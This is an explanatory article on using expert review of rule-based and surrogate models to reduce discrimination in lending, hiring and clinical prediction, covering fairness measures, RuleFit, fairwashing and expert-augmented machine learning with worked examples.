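# Expert correction of learned decision rules for fairness: how repeated review works, what it achieves and how it fails

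## What is corrected, by whom, and how unfairness is measured

Expert correction of decision rules is a method for making machine-learning models less discriminatory. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. The models learn from records of earlier cases and can learn any discrimination those records contain. Technicians write out what a model has learned as rules and show them to people who know the field, who change the rules they judge unfair. The technicians then measure the model's decisions for unfairness again, and the process usually takes more than one pass.

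### How a model comes to discriminate

The training data for a lending model are a table in which each row is a past applicant. The last column holds the loan officer's decision, and the others hold facts such as income and missed payments. A learning algorithm looks for a way to reproduce the last column from the others. To build a decision tree, the easiest kind of model to follow, the algorithm tries yes-or-no questions such as "two or more missed payments?", keeps the one that best separates grants from refusals, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Each path from the top of the finished tree to one of its ends is a decision rule, an if-then statement such as "if two or more missed payments, refuse". Neural networks and many other models contain no such rules, so researchers first train a readable tree to imitate them.

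The search cannot distinguish good reasons from prejudice in the officers' past decisions. If officers refused women more often than men with the same finances, a question about sex improves the match with the record, and the algorithm will tend to use it. Sex is here a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on the basis of which the law, or the body reviewing the model, forbids unequal treatment. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a case at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school had too many applicants, so it built a program to sort them, using its earlier admission files as training data. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had done so.

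Deleting the column for sex or race does not reliably solve this, because other columns carry some of the same information. A proxy is a permitted attribute that stands in for a protected one because the two are correlated. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose model finds that people in one postcode often default. The model has no data on race, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing everyone who lives there harms one racial group. A proxy can also be relevant to the decision. Postcode may predict both default and race, in which case removing it also removes information that helps the bank predict default.

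Some discrimination enters before a model learns any rules, through the choice of what it should predict. An employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from work. If immigrants tend to live further out, they will score worse however well they do the job. Someone who reads only the rules could find every one of them sensible, because the fault is in the employer's definition.

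### Reviewing rules and overseeing cases

A reviewer is a field expert who inspects the rules and may change them before the model is used on anyone. An overseer sees the model's output on a single case once the model is in use, and may override it by deciding differently. Removing a rule affects every later applicant it would have covered, while an override affects only one applicant and does not change how the model handles similar cases.

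Reviewers and overseers also see different information. A reviewer examines a general pattern without a particular applicant, while an overseer judges individual applicants and usually does not see the pattern. An overseer may therefore find each refusal plausible and not notice that the rule refuses three times as many people from one group as from another. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people in this position may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's recommendations. Whether overseers reduce discrimination in practice is an empirical question with its own literature.

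*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between feedback on the model in general and feedback on particular data points. For example, a radiologist can tell the developers which region of an X-ray matters, or can label individual scans. Both kinds of feedback change the model, whereas overrides change it only if someone collects them and trains on them. The paper also distinguishes the expert, who may be a doctor or a social worker with no knowledge of machine learning, from the practitioner, who has to turn the expert's opinion into a change in the software. An expert may also conclude that no model should be used in the setting.

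One pass of inspecting the rules, altering them and measuring the results is a round. Käppel, Neuberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-In-The-Loop Approach for Improving Fairness in Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, set out a version for models that predict the next step in an administrative or medical process. In outline:

1. The practitioner puts the trained model into readable form, as a tree of rules.
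2. Reviewers look at the rules that use a protected attribute and judge whether the use is justified at that point. If there are several reviewers, someone combines their judgements into one.
3. The reviewers delete a rule they find unfair, or have the algorithm rebuild that part of the tree without the attribute.
4. The practitioner retrains the original model on the altered tree's decisions.
5. The practitioner extracts the rules again and measures the new decisions, and the reviewers check that the change had the effect they wanted.

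The process stops when the reviewers find nothing to remove. If a removal has only shifted the bias onto a proxy, Käppel and colleagues expect this to be obvious to the expert in the next round. That seems optimistic, because a rule about postcodes, unlike one that mentions sex, looks like any other rule until someone counts whom it affects.

### Measuring unfairness: a loan example

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Its model has no column for group membership. It has learned two rules for refusal and grants every other application:

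- Rule 1: if two or more missed payments, refuse.
- Rule 2: if renting and under two years at the address, refuse.

No applicant falls under both. Suppose also that the bank knows whether each applicant would repay, including those it rejects, although no real lender knows this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals under Rule 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals under Rule 2 | 50 | 150 |
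| Grants | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) |
| Applicants who would repay | 350 | 330 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 60 | 100 |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the grant rates, the gap is $|P_A - P_B|$, here 20 percentage points. Käppel and colleagues use this measure and call it demographic parity difference. Much of its appeal is that it requires only the decisions and the applicants' group membership.

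The selection-rate ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, here 50/70, or 0.71. A bank that granted 7% of applications from A and 5% from B would have the same ratio, but a gap of only two percentage points instead of 20.

The best-known threshold for the ratio comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model, at 0.71, would fail this test. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If 7 of 10 applicants in one group get loans and 5 of 10 in the other, the ratio is also 0.71, but the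 difference could easily be chance. At the same rates with 500 applicants in each group, the difference is more than six standard errors.

The four-fifths rule never covered lending, where it can serve only as a benchmark, and its standing in employment is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, though they were still in effect. It objected that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to decide by race. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. In lending, the US consumer finance regulator removed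 liability for unequal results from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree.

The ratio is still calculated the same way, but the reasons that reviewers give may matter more than they did. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral change amounts to intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An American employer that accepted this view would want its reviewers to remove a rule because the rule has no sensible connection to the job, not because removing it raises the ratio.

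A third measure, the gap in wrongful refusals, is the difference between two groups in the share of people who deserved a favourable decision but were refused by the model. In group A, the model refuses 60 of the 350 applicants who would repay, or 17.1%. In group B, it refuses 100 of 330, or 30.3%. The gap is about 13 percentage points.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this, because it is 76% in both groups. In group A, the model approves 290 people who repay their loans and refuses 90 who would have defaulted. In group B, it approves 230 who repay and refuses 150 who would have defaulted. Each group therefore has 380 correct decisions out of 500.

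The whole 20-point gap in selection rates comes from Rule 2. Rule 1 rejects 100 people from each group, so with Rule 1 alone the bank would grant 80% of applications from each. Rule 2 lowers that rate by 10 points for A and 30 points for B. Of the 200 people Rule 2 covers, 150 belong to B, although B makes up half of the applicants. Rule 2 mentions neither group, but renting with a short stay at the address works as a proxy for membership of B, whatever else it may indicate.

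### Why the measures can conflict

When the groups differ in their outcomes, a model generally cannot do well on all of these measures at once.

In the example, 70% of A and 66% of B would repay. A perfect model would lend to exactly those people. It would make no wrongful refusals in either group but would still have a selection-rate gap of four points. To close that gap, the bank would have to refuse 20 people in A who would repay, or lend to 20 in B who would not. The conflict between equal selection rates and avoiding wrongful refusals is mild here (the perfect model's ratio of selection rates is 0.94), but it grows with the difference in repayment rates.

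Two standards of fairness also conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a system that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not. The company behind the system disputed that this made it unfair. The disagreement depended largely on the choice of standard. ProPublica compared error rates. Another standard, calibration, requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group, so that 80% of people with an 80% risk score go on to reoffend, whether they are Black or white. Citing work by Chouldechova from 2017, Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that a calibrated system cannot also have equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

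The loan example shows why. Let $d$ be the share of a group that would default, $t$ the share of those defaulters whom the model refuses, and $c$ the share of its refusals that fall on real defaulters. The rate of wrongful refusals $w$ then follows from the definitions:

$$w = \frac{d}{1-d} \cdot \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot t$$

If $c$ and $t$ are the same in both groups but $d$ differs, $w$ must differ too, except in the trivial cases where the model refuses no defaulters or no good payers. In the example, $c$ is 60% in both groups (90 of 150 refusals in A, 150 of 250 in B), so the bank can truthfully claim that a refusal indicates the same risk of default in both groups. An applicant from B who would repay can still correctly object that the model is nearly twice as likely to refuse them as a similar applicant from A.

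The formula also shows how much of the gap the difference in outcomes would make unavoidable. If $t$ were 60% in both groups, the wrongful refusal rate would be 17.1% in A and 20.6% in B, a gap of 3.5 points. The other ten or so points arise because the model refuses 88% of the defaulters in B, compared with 60% in A, and refuses more good payers along with them.

### Why ask experts, and why doubt them

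The measures identify Rule 2 as possibly unfair, but they cannot settle whether it is. The counts would be the same whether short tenancies reliably predict default or the rule reflects loan officers' past dislike of a certain kind of applicant. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of lending.

Käppel and colleagues go further and argue that the same attribute can be fair to use at one point in a process and unfair at another. A hospital may have good reason to consider a patient's sex when choosing a treatment, but not when deciding whether to admit the patient. Deleting sex from the data removes both uses. They argue that automatic methods that penalise every influence of a protected attribute do the same, because these methods do not distinguish legitimate influences from unfair ones.

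The researchers measured how correction affected accuracy on 10,000 simulated cases from a cancer-screening process in which some uses of age and sex were medically justified and others were not. Without any protected attributes, the model predicted the next step correctly 81.6% of the time. When the researchers removed only the unjustified uses, it reached 84.8%. The selection-rate gap was close to zero in both cases. The uncorrected model scored 89.0%, with a gap of almost 100 percentage points. At least part of its higher accuracy came from reproducing discrimination that the researchers had built into the records, because the same records were used to test it.

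No experts took part in this experiment. The researchers planted the unfair decisions and assumed that reviewers had found them all and agreed on them. The result is good evidence that a correct review works better than blanket deletion in a case like this one, but it provides no evidence that real reviewers would get it right. *FairLoop* (2025) describes software that lets people without programming skills edit such trees, but it too leaves the software's effectiveness for later study. The software has no built-in fairness measures, so users can judge a change only by looking at the tree, which would not show them the 150 against 50 in Rule 2.

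Experts may share the bias in the data. At the British medical school, the program learned to mark women down from the decisions of the people who best knew how to select students. If those selectors had reviewed the program's rules, they might well have found nothing odd. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many people discriminate too, so a model that looks bad compared with an ideal decision-maker may be no worse than the real ones.

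Reviewing rules may bring out better judgement than deciding cases. A selector who marks down one woman can find something in her file to justify it, but might object to a written rule that marks down all women. This is a conjecture, and it probably holds least well for proxies, since a bias in the form of Rule 2 looks like ordinary prudence. Editing can also introduce bias, and Käppel and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to do so deliberately. The bank would detect this by measuring again after the edit only if it measured outcomes for the group that the new rule harms.

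## Turning a model into rules that an expert can read

To give reviewers rules they can read, a practitioner can either train a model that consists of rules from the start, or keep an unreadable model and train a second, readable one to imitate it. With the second approach, reviewers don't read the model that makes the decisions, and the imitation they read can be wrong about the people the review should protect.

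### Learning a readable model directly

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, counts decision trees, rule lists and a method called RuleFit among the models that are readable by design. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements with a default at the end. The computer applies the first rule that fits the applicant. The fifth rule therefore applies only if none of the first four fits, which is easy to forget when reading it alone.

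A single tree or short list is often less accurate than a combination of hundreds of trees, which nobody can read. RuleFit, the method of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, tries to get similar accuracy from a manageable number of rules:

1. Grow several hundred small trees, each on a different random sample of the training data. Each new tree partly corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
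2. Turn every path from the top of a tree to any point below it into a rule. A tree with $t$ ends yields $2(t-1)$ rules, so 500 trees with six ends each yield 5,000.
3. Give each rule a weight, and predict by adding up the weights of the rules that fit the applicant.
4. Choose the weights so that the predictions match the records, but charge a price for every weight that is not zero. Drop the rules that end up with a weight of zero.

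Let $r_k(x)$ be 1 if applicant $x$ meets the conditions of rule $k$, and 0 otherwise. The model's score is

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k r_k(x)$$

and the weights $a_k$ are those that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k|$$

Here $L$ measures how far the score is from the recorded decision $y_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, the lasso penalty. A rule keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty on that weight. Friedman and Popescu report that 80–90% of the weights typically fall to zero. The loan model from the previous section fits this form with $a_0 = 1$ and a weight of −2 for each of its two rules, if the bank grants every application with a positive score.

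A model can be readable without losing much accuracy, at least for data in tables. On 100 simulated datasets, RuleFit was on average slightly more accurate than the tree combinations that Friedman and Popescu compared it with. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) found that a later version of RuleFit predicted about as well as random forests, a standard method that averages many trees, while using fewer variables. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used RuleFit to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from 24,508 records. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among patients who died and among those who survived) was 74.4% for the 126 resulting rules and 67.3% for a random forest.

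The penalty can remove rules that matter for fairness. Friedman and Popescu apply a heavier penalty to rules that cover very few cases, because estimates from a handful of people are unreliable. Rules that affect only a small minority are therefore the most likely to disappear from the list. The penalty also tends to keep only one of two rules that cover nearly the same people. If a rule about postcode and a rule about nationality are close substitutes, the final list may contain only the postcode rule, and a reviewer who looks for protected attributes will find none.

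The combined effect of the rules may be unclear even when each rule is easy to understand. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines RuleFit and two similar methods on five datasets and describes how their rules overlap. Several rules can apply to one applicant, some can use the same attributes but move the score in opposite directions, and others repeat a condition with slightly different thresholds. A reviewer who objects to a rule that subtracts 0.4 points from renters' scores may not notice another rule that adds 0.3 points for most of them.

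### Imitating an unreadable model

In distillation, the practitioner runs an existing model on a set of cases and trains a decision tree on its outputs instead of on the original decisions. The tree is a surrogate, a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. Käppel and colleagues used distillation, citing earlier evidence that a tree distilled from a stronger model outperforms one trained directly on the same data. Distillation also lets an organisation keep its existing model. The practitioner doesn't need new records to train the surrogate, because the model can produce an output for any applicant, real or invented.

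The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model. For a surrogate $c$, a model $b$ and a set of cases $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ.

A high overall figure can conceal very poor fidelity for a small group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 50 of them belong to a minority:

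| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 950 | 50 |
| Refusals by the model | 190 (20%) | 45 (90%) |
| Refusals by the surrogate | 190 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Cases on which the two agree | 940 (98.9%) | 10 (20%) |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. But the model grants 80% of majority applications and 10% of minority ones, a selection-rate gap of 70 percentage points. Someone who read only the surrogate would conclude that minority applications were granted at a slightly higher rate than majority ones.

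This can happen without anyone intending it, because the tree-building algorithm selects questions that improve the overall match, and a question that got every minority case right would raise fidelity by only four points. If the practitioner has limited the size of the tree, questions that improve the match for the other 950 people may fill it.

### Which rules to show first

A model can have more rules than reviewers have time to read, so the practitioner needs to rank them. One simple method is to rank rules by how much their coverage, the share of a group they apply to, differs between groups. In the loan model from the previous section, this puts Rule 2 (renting with a short stay), which applies mostly to group B, ahead of Rule 1 (missed payments), which covers both groups equally.

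In RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu measure a rule's importance by $|a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$, where $a_k$ is the rule's weight and $s_k$ is the share of all cases that it covers. The two loan rules have the same weight and each covers 200 of 1,000 applicants, so they tie. Friedman and Popescu also give a version that averages a rule's influence within any chosen subset of cases. By that measure, Rule 2 is about 19% more important than Rule 1 within group B.

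A second way of ranking rules, the extended lift, comes from Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. It uses a rule's confidence, the share of people meeting the rule's conditions who get the outcome it names. If $G$ is membership of a protected group and $X$ stands for the rule's other conditions, then

$$\text{elift} = \frac{\text{conf}(G, X \rightarrow \text{refuse})}{\text{conf}(X \rightarrow \text{refuse})}$$

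An extended lift of 1 means that adding the protected attribute makes no difference. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the longer journal version by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives the example of a city where 25% of all residents, but 75% of Black residents, get a bad credit rating. The extended lift is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The paper leaves the user to decide what value counts as discriminatory.

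The denominator of lift includes the protected group itself, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The loan model refuses 50% of group B and 40% of all applicants, a lift of 1.25, although it refuses B 1.67 times as often as A. Lift also depends on which outcome is measured. In a German credit dataset, Ruggieri and colleagues found a subset of applicants in which 84.6% of women who were not single had a good rating, compared with 96.3% of everyone in the subset. The lift for good ratings is 0.88, which looks mild, but the lift for bad ratings is 4.15.

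A rule can also rank at the top because it rests on few cases. In the German dataset, which has 1,000 records, one rule about older applicants reached a lift of 9. It concerned 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. Two of them had a bad rating, and both were over 52. Ruggieri and colleagues required only that a rule hold for at least 1% of the records, and obtained 1.45 million candidate rules that mentioned a protected attribute. With so many, some will have a high lift by chance, so a practitioner should set a minimum number of cases and treat the ranking as a list of rules to investigate.

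The direct form of the extended lift also cannot detect proxies. Rule 2 of the loan model refuses everyone it covers, whichever group they belong to, so adding group membership leaves its confidence at 100% and its lift at 1. Pedreschi and colleagues addressed this by adding background knowledge such as census data. Suppose the records contain no data on race but show that 95% of people in a neighbourhood have a bad rating, and the census shows that 80% of its residents are Black. Of every 100 people there, five have a good rating. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or about 94%, have a bad rating. The rate of bad ratings in the city as a whole is 25%, so the lift is at least 3.75.

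This shows a heavy burden on Black residents, but other residents share much of it. At least 15 of the 20 other residents must have a bad rating, a lift of 3 or more. The rule is a racial proxy because the neighbourhood is 80% Black, and coverage by group shows this more clearly.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out suspicious patterns helps. *Better Decision Support through Exploratory Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* reports a user test of software that either suppressed discriminatory patterns or flagged them. Both approaches raised the share of correct decisions. Suppression worked better for people making decisions themselves, while flagging was more accurate for people monitoring decisions for discrimination, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

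### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

Many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well, and some look much fairer than others, so someone who wants to defend an unfair model can search for one that makes it look fair. In the loan example, a surrogate with only Rule 1 would agree with the model on 80% of applicants and show no selection-rate gap, because it would leave out Rule 2. The best possible surrogate without a gap would reach 90%, since it would have to change at least 100 of the 1,000 decisions. Hiding a gap lowers fidelity less when the affected group is smaller. For the minority of 50 in the table above, changing 35 decisions would hide a gap of 70 points and leave fidelity at 96.5%.

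In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a computer can run this search systematically. They trained random forests to predict who earned more than $50,000, using US census records, and who would reoffend, using Florida records that ProPublica had collected. They then imagined a group of people demanding an explanation of the model's decisions. Their algorithm generated rule lists that imitated the model on that group, with penalties for unfairness, errors and length. The researchers picked the list with the highest fidelity among those with no more than half the model's selection-rate gap.

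On the census data, the gap between men and women fell from 13 points in the model to 5.8 in the rule list, with a fidelity of 90.8%. According to a separate auditing tool, sex was the second most influential attribute in the model and the least influential in the rule list. On the Florida data, the racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

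In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) extended the test to four datasets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. In every combination, they found a surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness and with fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on Taiwanese credit-card data. The credit-card result is less alarming because the selection-rate gap there was only two or three points to begin with. The surrogates also did about as well on people outside the group they were built for, so testing them on new cases would usually not expose the manipulation.

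Even a surrogate that matches all of a model's decisions can misstate the reasons for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a simple case. If a forbidden attribute and a permitted one always have the same value, the model can use the forbidden attribute while the surrogate uses the permitted one, and their outputs will never differ.

They then tested whether such explanations fool people who know the field. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. All of them ruled out race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. They showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one of three sets of imitation rules, and asked whether they would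 trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the two preferred facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, so one person's answer moves a figure by roughly ten points, but the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large for the small sample to explain. The students' comments confirmed that they had looked mainly for race and gender. Reviewers who follow Käppel and colleagues' procedure do much the same when they search a surrogate tree for splits on protected attributes. They will find no such splits if the surrogate has replaced those attributes with correlated ones.

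### What a reviewer can ask for

The most useful request is for fidelity in each group separately. A surrogate's rate of favourable decisions in a group can differ from the model's by no more than the share of that group on which the two disagree. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the fidelities in two groups, it follows that

$$|\text{gap}_{\text{model}} - \text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}}| \le (1 - f_A) + (1 - f_B)$$

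If fidelity is 98% in both groups, the model's true gap is within four points of the surrogate's. In the table of 950 and 50 applicants, the bound is about 81 points, so the surrogate is almost useless for estimating the gap. Fidelity measured in a small group is also uncertain, and a measurement of 90% among 50 people has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

A large difference in fidelity between groups is a warning sign, though not proof of bad faith. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some divergence between groups, and that no known method can rule out fairwashing in general. A surrogate built in good faith may also need more data. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a small language model learned to imitate one that detects hateful text. Its estimate of the difference in performance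 between groups matched the original's only after about 500 to 750 examples, and the researchers decided not to rely on it for their audit.

Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by having the practitioner measure unfairness on the original model, since the choice of surrogate can't affect that result. The practitioner can also change the recorded race or sex of real applicants, and nothing else, and run the model again. That would have exposed the bail model, but not the loan model, which has no column for group membership. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar by letting six more students ask how the bail model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted it, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

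Anyone who tests the original model assumes that the organisation uses the same model during the test and afterwards. An outside auditor may have reason to doubt this, because companies often know in advance when an audit will happen. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a platform that switches to a more lenient moderation model for the audit and then switches back. The paper proposes that auditors use their own labelled cases to check whether the model's answers are plausible.

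### How many rules, and how long

The size of a rule set depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures complexity as the total number of conditions across all rules. The loan model has one rule with one condition and one with two, so its complexity is 3. In RuleFit, the practitioner controls rule length through the size of the trees, because a tree with $t$ end nodes cannot produce a rule with more than $t-1$ conditions.

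How many rules are too many depends on what people have to do with them. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits bedside checklists to six rules so that clinicians can memorise them, and finds that accuracy improves little after four or five. Reviewers can handle more because they take the rules one at a time and don't have to remember them. The 15 clinicians who rated the 126 rules of Gennatas and colleagues took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. But they were estimating patients' risk of death, and deciding whether a rule is a proxy for race probably takes longer. Neither study measured whether people notice an unfair rule.

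A tight limit on the number of rules may also make the model worse. RuleFit started with about 2,000 candidate rules in the intensive-care data, and Gennatas and colleagues suggest that having experts rate all of them might have produced a better model. At the same pace, each clinician would have needed almost 11 hours to do so.

Short rules can also hide discrimination against people who combine several characteristics. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that a lender may treat women fairly overall while making it very hard for older women to get a car loan. A rule needs three conditions (sex, age and the purpose of the loan) to express that pattern, so a reviewer whose rules have at most two conditions will not see it.

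## Asking experts what they think of each rule

In their intensive-care study, Gennatas and colleagues described the group of patients that each rule picks out and asked clinicians to estimate the group's risk, instead of showing them the rule with the model's estimate and asking whether it looked right. The researchers withheld the group's recorded death rate, and where the clinicians' estimates differed from the records, they looked for the reason. *Humans as Mitigators of Biases in Risk Prediction via Field Studies* (Wang, Mishra and Mishra, 2022) later used the same method to try to make models fairer.

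### Estimating before seeing the model's answer

Expert-Augmented Machine Learning, as Gennatas and colleagues call their procedure, goes as follows:

1. The practitioner turns each rule into a description of a group. The screen shows the group's typical value and range for each attribute in the rule, such as age 56 (16 to 74), and below them the same figures for all patients.
2. Each expert sees the groups one at a time, in random order, and rates how belonging to the group changes the risk of death, from 1 (lowers it a lot) to 5 (raises it a lot).
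3. The practitioner averages the ratings and ranks the rules from lowest to highest perceived risk.
4. The practitioner ranks the same rules by each group's actual death rate in the records.
5. The practitioner subtracts one rank from the other.

The result is the delta ranking, the difference between a rule's rank by risk in the data and its rank by risk in the experts' judgement:

$$\Delta\text{Rank}_k = \text{Rank}^{\text{data}}_k - \text{Rank}^{\text{experts}}_k$$

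A rule that ranks 30th in the data and 79th with the experts has a delta ranking of −49, which means the experts think the group is in much more danger than the records suggest. (The subtraction appears in the paper in both orders, and the order used here matches its table of results.) Because ranks are relative, the measure does not detect an error the experts make on every rule, such as rating every group one point too high.

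Experts make their estimates without seeing an answer first, because people who see one tend to move towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates with and without AI advice. On average, their final answers lay about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's, whether the change made them better or worse. If reviewers of rules shifted that far, their disagreements would shrink by about half on average.

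In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied whether people made their judgment before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain the witness statements from three criminal cases, along with a supposed AI assessment of guilt that was wrong in the last case. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. In the other two cases, where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its assessments first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The result for the wrong assessment matters more here because the purpose of a review is to find the model's mistakes.

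It is less clear whether the benefit lasts once people see the assessment. When the people who had judged alone saw the wrong assessment and could revise their verdict, only 43.2% ended up right, not reliably better than the 34.2% among those who saw the assessment first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a more durable effect among trainee teachers. Given misleading advice, trainees who had first recorded their own judgement got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who had not. With good advice, the order made no significant difference.

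The clinicians who rated rules for Gennatas and colleagues never saw the death rates, so the rates could not influence their answers. A practitioner who wants to discuss the results with the experts afterwards should at least keep the original ratings. The experiments on this effect all used single cases rather than rules, but the effect is probably not much weaker for rules.

### What the disagreements revealed

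The 24,508 records came from one Boston hospital, covered the years 2001 to 2008 and had 17 attributes each. The 15 clinicians who rated the 126 rules worked in another hospital system. Their ratings broadly agreed with the records. When the researchers sorted the rules into five bins by perceived risk, the actual death rate rose from each bin to the next. The researchers then examined the 12 rules where the ratings and the records disagreed most, six in each direction.

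The clinicians rated several groups of patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, as being at higher risk than the records suggested. A very low score normally means that the patient is gravely ill. But doctors cannot properly assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave all such patients the lowest possible score. Among patients with a low score, 28% of the 1,236 without a tube died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 with one. Because most of these patients had tubes, a low score looked much less dangerous in the records than it really is. Researchers were publishing about 1,600 papers a year using this database and had largely ignored the problem.

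The breathing tube also explained a disagreement in the other direction. The clinicians rated patients as low risk if they had plenty of oxygen in their blood relative to the air they were breathing, but the records showed a higher risk. Among patients whose oxygen ratio was above about 337, 4.6% of those without a tube died, which fits the clinicians' view, compared with 13% of those with a tube. About 60% of the group had a tube, which raised its overall death rate to about 10%.

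Missing data had made the confusion worse. More than half of the patients had no oxygen measurement, and nearly all of those patients had no tube. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average value, 332.6, which is just below the cutoff in two of the disputed rules. Those rules therefore partly separated patients who had a measurement from patients who did not.

The dataset had no column for the breathing tube, so the model used a stand-in for it, much as a lending model with no column for race can use postcode. The method is promising for fairness because it exposed this proxy without anyone having to suspect one. The clinicians knew what a high oxygen ratio should mean, and the records didn't match. In the loan example, an experienced lender who rated renters with a short stay as average risks would draw attention to Rule 2 in the same way, even without noticing that the rule mainly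 affects group B.

If the records are right, the clinicians underestimated the danger of high levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood, which earlier research had linked to death. They also overestimated the danger to patients over about 74 whose other signs were good. This second error matters for fairness because age is a protected attribute in many settings. If the researchers had replaced the death rates with the clinicians' ratings, the model would have exaggerated the risk to these older patients.

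So a large delta ranking shows where to investigate, but not who is right, and sometimes both sides are wrong. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, asked 25 clinicians about 46 rules for predicting when a child can come off a ventilator. The most disputed rule described children who had typically been on one for only 12 hours. None of them had come off successfully in the training data, so the group ranked lowest of the 46 for chance of success, while the clinicians ranked it 43rd, close to the highest. The success rate was 20% among other patients in the same unit and 40% at a second hospital, so the training data had understated the chance of success. But the researchers also suspect that the clinicians misread the 12 hours as a sign that doctors already thought the child was ready.

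A practitioner needs additional evidence to settle a disagreement. They can ask whoever maintains the records how a column was filled in, compare people with and without a suspected hidden factor, or look at newer cases. Gennatas and colleagues did all three for the disagreement about the breathing tube.

### Discarding the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also used the disagreements to alter the model. In the simple version, they dropped the most disputed rules and fitted new weights to the rest. In a gentler version, each rule stays available but pays a price for its weight that depends on the dispute. If $a_k$ is the weight of rule $k$ and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the experts' ratings of it, the penalty is

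$$\lambda \sum_{k} \frac{|\Delta\text{Rank}_k|}{s_k}\,|a_k|$$

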